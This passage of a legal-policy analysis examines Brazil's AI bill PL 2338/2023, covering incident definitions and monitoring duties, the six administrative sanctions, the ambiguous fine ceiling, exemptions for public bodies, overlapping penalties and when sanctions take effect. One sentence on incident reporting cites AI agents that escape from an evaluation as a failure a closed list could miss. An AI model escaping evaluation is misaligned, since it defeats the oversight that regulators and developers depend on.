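Batista, a professor who sent proposals to the Chamber in July 2025, wants the law to define more of these terms. An "adverse effect" would be an unwanted or unexpected consequence that could harm rights or legitimate interests, even when people use the system as instructed. An "adverse event" would be a failure or unexpected behaviour that reveals a risk or produces such an effect, even if it causes no immediate damage or security incident. In the hospital example, a wrong ranking that a doctor corrected at once would be an adverse event.

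He would also require companies to monitor adverse effects and incidents in proportion to the system's risk and the company's size. They would have to give users a plain-language document that lists known adverse effects and a contact for reporting incidents. He argues that early monitoring prevents later lawsuits and emergency measures, and that each authority may impose different demands if the law doesn't address monitoring.

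The definitions would be useful because near misses often reveal a fault before it hurts anyone. But none of his three proposals changes the reporting article, so companies would have to monitor adverse events but not necessarily report them to the regulator. His concern about inconsistent demands also applies less to incident reports than to other duties, at least under the June wording, because a single authority would set the deadline and severity criteria for everyone.

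One argument for leaving detail to regulation is that nobody can list all the important failures in advance. CGI.br makes this argument about the high-risk list, not incidents. It wants regulators to be able to add new uses to that list under criteria set in the law, after public participation and a regulatory impact analysis. The same reasoning applies to incidents, because legislators drafting a closed list in 2023 could easily have left out agents that escape from an evaluation.

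In its comments on the April 2024 draft, the ANPD (2024) proposed no change to the incident article but asked for a general power to issue rules under the law, because AI's rapid development would create new subjects to regulate. It also wanted public hearings and impact analyses before it issued any rules, in addition to the consultation the draft already required. These steps would probably improve the rules, but under the June condition they would also delay the first reports.

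The ANPD saw a similar danger elsewhere in the draft and asked Congress to give the executive 180 days to name the coordinating authority, so that the law would not take full effect without one. A deadline for the incident rules would follow the same logic. The regulator would still decide what the rules say, but it could not prevent the reporting duty from ever taking effect.

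## Fines, suspensions and other administrative sanctions

A hospital that concealed a dangerous failure in its triage software would break the duty to report it, and the regulator would then need some way to punish the hospital. Article 36 of the 2023 bill, in the version on the Senado Federal's record, offers six sanctions, which the authority can impose singly or together:

- a warning;
- a fine;
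- publication of the breach, once the authority has confirmed it;
- exclusion from regulatory sandboxes, or limits on taking part in them, for up to five years;
- suspension of a system's development, supply or operation, in part or in full, temporarily or permanently;
- a ban on processing particular databases.

The fine is the easiest sanction to compare with those in other laws, but suspension or a database ban could cost a company much more. A lender that had to switch off its credit model might need to assess every application by hand. It is unclear from the article whether a company could keep using a model it had already trained on a forbidden database.

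The June 2024 substitute kept the six sanctions in the same order. Senator Mecias de Jesus still referred to them by the same numbers when he proposed changes to the article in *Emenda Nº* 173 on 2 December 2024, so the list had probably not changed by then.

### From accusation to penalty

Before imposing any of these sanctions, the authority must hold administrative proceedings in which the company can defend itself. The 2023 bill also guarantees a right of appeal. The authority can instead settle a case if the company commits to fixing the problem.

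The authority chooses a penalty using twelve criteria, including the gravity of the breach, the harm, the company's gain or intended gain, its finances and any earlier offences. It must also keep the penalty in proportion to the fault.

Besides cooperation and prompt correction, the criteria reward good faith, good-practice policies and internal procedures that reduce risk. Article 30 of the 2023 bill adds that voluntarily joining a code of good practice may count as a sign of good faith. A single code could therefore earn a company credit three times, as good faith, as an internal procedure and as a good-practice policy. This encourages companies to adopt codes, including ones they mostly don't put into practice. The bill partly guards against this because its criterion on internal procedures refers to their "repeated and demonstrated" use.

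The authority can order preventive measures before or during proceedings if it has evidence or a well-founded fear that the company may cause irreparable or hard-to-repair harm, or may make the final decision ineffective. These measures include a coercive fine (*multa cominatória*), which typically grows each day until the company obeys.

Suppose the triage software's developer refuses to withdraw its faulty update, and the authority sets a coercive fine of R$500,000 a day. Coercive fines count towards the same total limit as an ordinary fine. If the limit for this developer is R$20 million, the daily fines reach it after forty days, and the authority may be unable to impose a final fine. If the company is willing to wait that long, an order to suspend the system would be more useful to the authority.

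The authority must also consult the public and then publish, in advance, its method for calculating penalties. The June substitute added a requirement for a regulatory impact analysis. Publishing the method first helps companies by showing how the authority will calculate a fine, but it can delay enforcement. The LGPD's sanctions took effect in August 2021, yet the ANPD did not issue its calculation rules until February 2023 and imposed its first fine that July.

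### One word in the fine clause

The 2023 bill limits a fine to R$50 million "in total" per infraction and, for a private company, to 2% of its group's turnover in Brazil in the previous financial year, excluding taxes. The natural reading is that both limits apply to a private company, so its maximum fine is the lower of the two.

In the June 2024 substitute, Gomes specified *gross* turnover and inserted "or" before the 2%. The extra word allows the argument that 2% is an alternative to the R$50 million limit. But the clause does not say which alternative prevails. It could be the higher of the two, or 2% could be the only limit for private companies. The maximum fine for one infraction would then be:

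| Group's turnover in Brazil | Both limits bind | Higher limit prevails | Only the 2% limit applies |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| R$1 billion | R$20 million | R$50 million | R$20 million |
| R$2.5 billion | R$50 million | R$50 million | R$50 million |
| R$10 billion | R$50 million | R$200 million | R$200 million |

The first reading still seems best. The June text keeps the words "in total" after the R$50 million limit, and the rule on coercive fines refers to "the total limit" in the singular. The new "or" also fits badly into the Portuguese sentence, which suggests a drafting slip. Courts are usually reluctant to read an ambiguous clause as imposing the heavier penalty. Still, a regulator seeking R$200 million could reply that Gomes must have added the "or" for a reason.

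The best evidence on the Senate text favours the lower ceiling. Loeser e Hadad Advogados' *Senado aprova Projeto de Lei que regulamenta uso de IA no Brasil* (2024) describes penalties of up to R$50 million per infraction, depending on the group's gross turnover. On that description, turnover can reduce the maximum but cannot raise it. However, a summary cannot fully settle a dispute about one word, so the Chamber should make the wording unambiguous.

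Article 52 of the LGPD is clearer. It sets the fine at up to 2% of the group's turnover in Brazil, then caps it at R$50 million per infraction. Using the same order in the bill would remove the ambiguity.

By contrast, the EU's AI Act lets the maximum fine rise with a large company's turnover. For banned practices, the maximum is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For most other breaches, it is €15 million or 3%, again whichever is higher. A group with worldwide turnover equivalent to R$10 billion could face a fine of R$700 million for a banned practice, fourteen times the Brazilian maximum if both of Brazil's limits apply.

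### Is the ceiling too low or too high?

Loeser e Hadad Advogados call the bill's sanctions severe. That description fits a company with R$1 billion in turnover, which could be fined R$20 million, or about a week's sales. But a group with R$10 billion in turnover could be fined only R$50 million for one infraction, or less than two days' sales, and the proportion is smaller still for larger groups. If a breach saves such a group more than R$50 million, the fine alone gives it little reason to comply.

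The bill's use of Brazilian turnover also favours foreign developers. If a group sells R$100 million of services in Brazil, it can be fined at most R$2 million per infraction, even if it earns hundreds of times as much elsewhere. Using worldwide turnover would correct this only if Congress also raised the R$50 million limit for the largest groups.

The alternative reading, in which the higher limit prevails, is dangerous for small companies. A start-up with R$5 million in turnover could be fined up to R$50 million, ten times its annual sales, compared with at most R$100,000 if both limits apply. The proportionality rule should prevent a fine near that size, but the start-up would have to rely on the regulator's restraint. The EU avoids this problem by applying the lower limit to small and medium-sized companies.

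Experience with the LGPD suggests that the 2% limit protects small firms. The ANPD's first fine went to a very small telemarketing company, which had to pay R$7,200 for each of two infractions because of the limit. But the limit also weakens enforcement against a company that has a widely used system and almost no revenue. A fine capped at 2% of its revenue would be almost nothing, so the authority would have to rely on the other five sanctions.

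The maximum fine also depends on how the authority counts infractions. If a bank's faulty model wrongly refuses ten thousand customers, the sanctions article in neither the 2023 bill nor the June substitute specifies whether that is one infraction or ten thousand. A regulator might more plausibly count each breached duty as one infraction. If the bank had also skipped its impact assessment and failed to report the incident, three infractions would raise the maximum from R$50 million to R$150 million. The calculation rules could therefore matter as much as the ceiling, and Congress should at least specify whether repeated harm from the same fault counts once.

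### Banned systems and public bodies

The authority has less choice when a company develops, supplies or uses an excessive-risk system. The 2023 bill and the June substitute both require at least a fine and, for a legal entity, suspension of its activities, whereas the ordinary sanction suspends only the system. On a literal reading, a retailer that used one banned program to manipulate children could have to close part of its business.

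The compulsory penalty can still be light, because the clause sets no minimum fine and allows the suspension to be partial and provisional. A lenient authority could impose a small fine and briefly suspend the unit that ran the program. The clause mainly prevents the authority from issuing only a warning.

The compulsory penalty in the June text may have been removed before the Senate vote. The version that de Jesus proposed in December omits it but keeps the paragraphs that came before and after it. In his justification, de Jesus explains several other changes but does not mention removing the penalty, so Gomes had probably dropped it already. If so, the authority could respond to a banned use with only a warning, which would be odd for the tier that the bill treats as most dangerous.

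The June substitute also allowed the authority to apply every sanction except fines to public bodies. This mostly narrowed the sanctions, because the 2023 bill already counted public bodies among its regulated agents and did not exempt them from fines. The December amendment repeats the June clause, and Gomes had no obvious reason to remove it in the last days, so the exemption probably reached the Senate text.

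The exemption is sensible because fining a public hospital would mostly take money from its patients. The LGPD exempts public bodies from fines too. The June clause also leaves officials answerable under the laws on civil servants and misconduct in office. But regulators may hesitate to suspend a system that a public service depends on, which would leave only a warning or bad publicity.

In June, public bodies' exemption from fines also conflicted with the compulsory fine. The ban on social scoring applies only to the state, so every body that could break it was exempt from the required penalty. If the Chamber restores the compulsory penalty, it should make suspension the minimum for public bodies.

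### Several penalties for the same conduct

Suppose the bank from the mortgage example built its scoring system on data it had no right to use, misled customers about the score and never assessed the system's impact. The ANPD could fine it under the LGPD, a consumer agency could fine it under the Consumer Defense Code, and the Central Bank could fine it under the AI law. For a group with at least R$2.5 billion in turnover, one infraction under the LGPD and one under the AI law could alone bring fines of up to R$100 million. Under both the 2023 bill and the June substitute, the AI law's sanctions do not replace those in the LGPD or the Consumer Defense Code.

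The overlap would be more awkward for recruitment software, because the ANPD would enforce both the LGPD and the AI law against an employer. A company could reasonably object if the ANPD fined it twice over the same program.

At the committee meeting of 4 July 2024, Esperidião Amin, a senator from Santa Catarina, said the bill's overlap with other laws was the core of his concern, according to Senado Federal's *20ª* (2024). He said Gomes's opening remarks had reassured him, but he would believe it when he saw the text. He evidently was not satisfied. On 5 December, Amin (2024) proposed in *Emenda Nº (ao PL 2338/2023)* that nobody should face penalties under the AI law as well as the LGPD or the Consumer Defense Code for the same conduct, and that the AI law should prevail.

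De Jesus wanted to prevent double punishment in the opposite way. Under his amendment, the AI law's sanctions would apply only if no other law already punished the conduct. He argued that overlapping fines could turn the law into a means of raising revenue. He also wanted sector regulators to impose the sanctions. There would be two levels of appeal, and companies would have a chance to correct minor breaches before proceedings began. The money from fines would go to a national science fund to be spent on AI projects.

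Both proposals would have created new problems. Amin's wording covered civil and criminal penalties as well as administrative ones. Read literally, it could have let a warning under the AI law block a prosecution under the Consumer Defense Code. De Jesus's version could have stopped a regulator from suspending a discriminatory scoring system because the LGPD already punished the misuse of data behind it. It also let only sector regulators impose the sanctions, which could have left nobody to punish breaches in markets without a regulator.

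Gomes rejected de Jesus's amendment on 5 December because it resembled four amendments he had already considered, including on double punishment, according to the minutes (Senado Federal, *Ata da 24ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial*, 2024). De Jesus had written one of the four, and Laércio Oliveira, Carlos Portinho and Izalci Lucas had written the others. The objection to double punishment therefore had some support in the Senate, but it never changed the text.

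Gomes partly accepted a separate amendment by De Jesus on regulators and rewrote article 47 to make clear that the ANPD acts only where no sector regulator exists. The June text had left this unclear, because one article gave sector regulators the power to punish and another assigned the sanctions to the coordinating authority.

The Senado Federal's procedural record shows that Amin withdrew his amendment on 9 December, along with thirteen others. He also filed fourteen new amendments between 5 and 10 December, so he may have been replacing the first set. None of the new amendments altered the bill.

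The argument for separate penalties is that the three laws punish different failures. A bank can handle personal data lawfully and still run a dangerous system, or assess the system properly and still mislead customers. If one penalty excluded the rest, companies would have a reason to seek out the mildest regulator first. But the argument is much weaker when two authorities punish the same act, such as failing to tell customers that a program made a decision about them.

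The bill already partly addresses this problem, since one of its twelve criteria requires the authority to consider any final penalties the company has received for the same unlawful act. Decree-Law 4.657, Brazil's general law on applying legal rules, similarly requires authorities to consider earlier sanctions of the same kind for the same facts. Neither rule specifies how much to deduct, and the bill's criterion does not help when two cases are still running. A duty to coordinate parallel cases and deduct earlier fines would meet most of the senators' objection while leaving all three laws enforceable.

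### When the sanctions would begin

The Senate text's rules on the regulators' structure and powers apply at once, but Loeser e Hadad Advogados note that the sanctions do not. If the sanctions start with the general provisions, after 730 days, regulators will be unable to enforce the bans on excessive-risk systems with fines or suspensions under the AI law for the bans' first 550 days, or about 18 months. The corresponding gap in the EU was six months.

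Victims could still go to court during that time, and regulators could still enforce the LGPD and consumer law. But regulators could do little to a company running a banned system that broke neither law. The Chamber could close most of the gap by bringing the sanctions for banned systems into force on the same day as the bans, provided the regulators had published their calculation rules by then.
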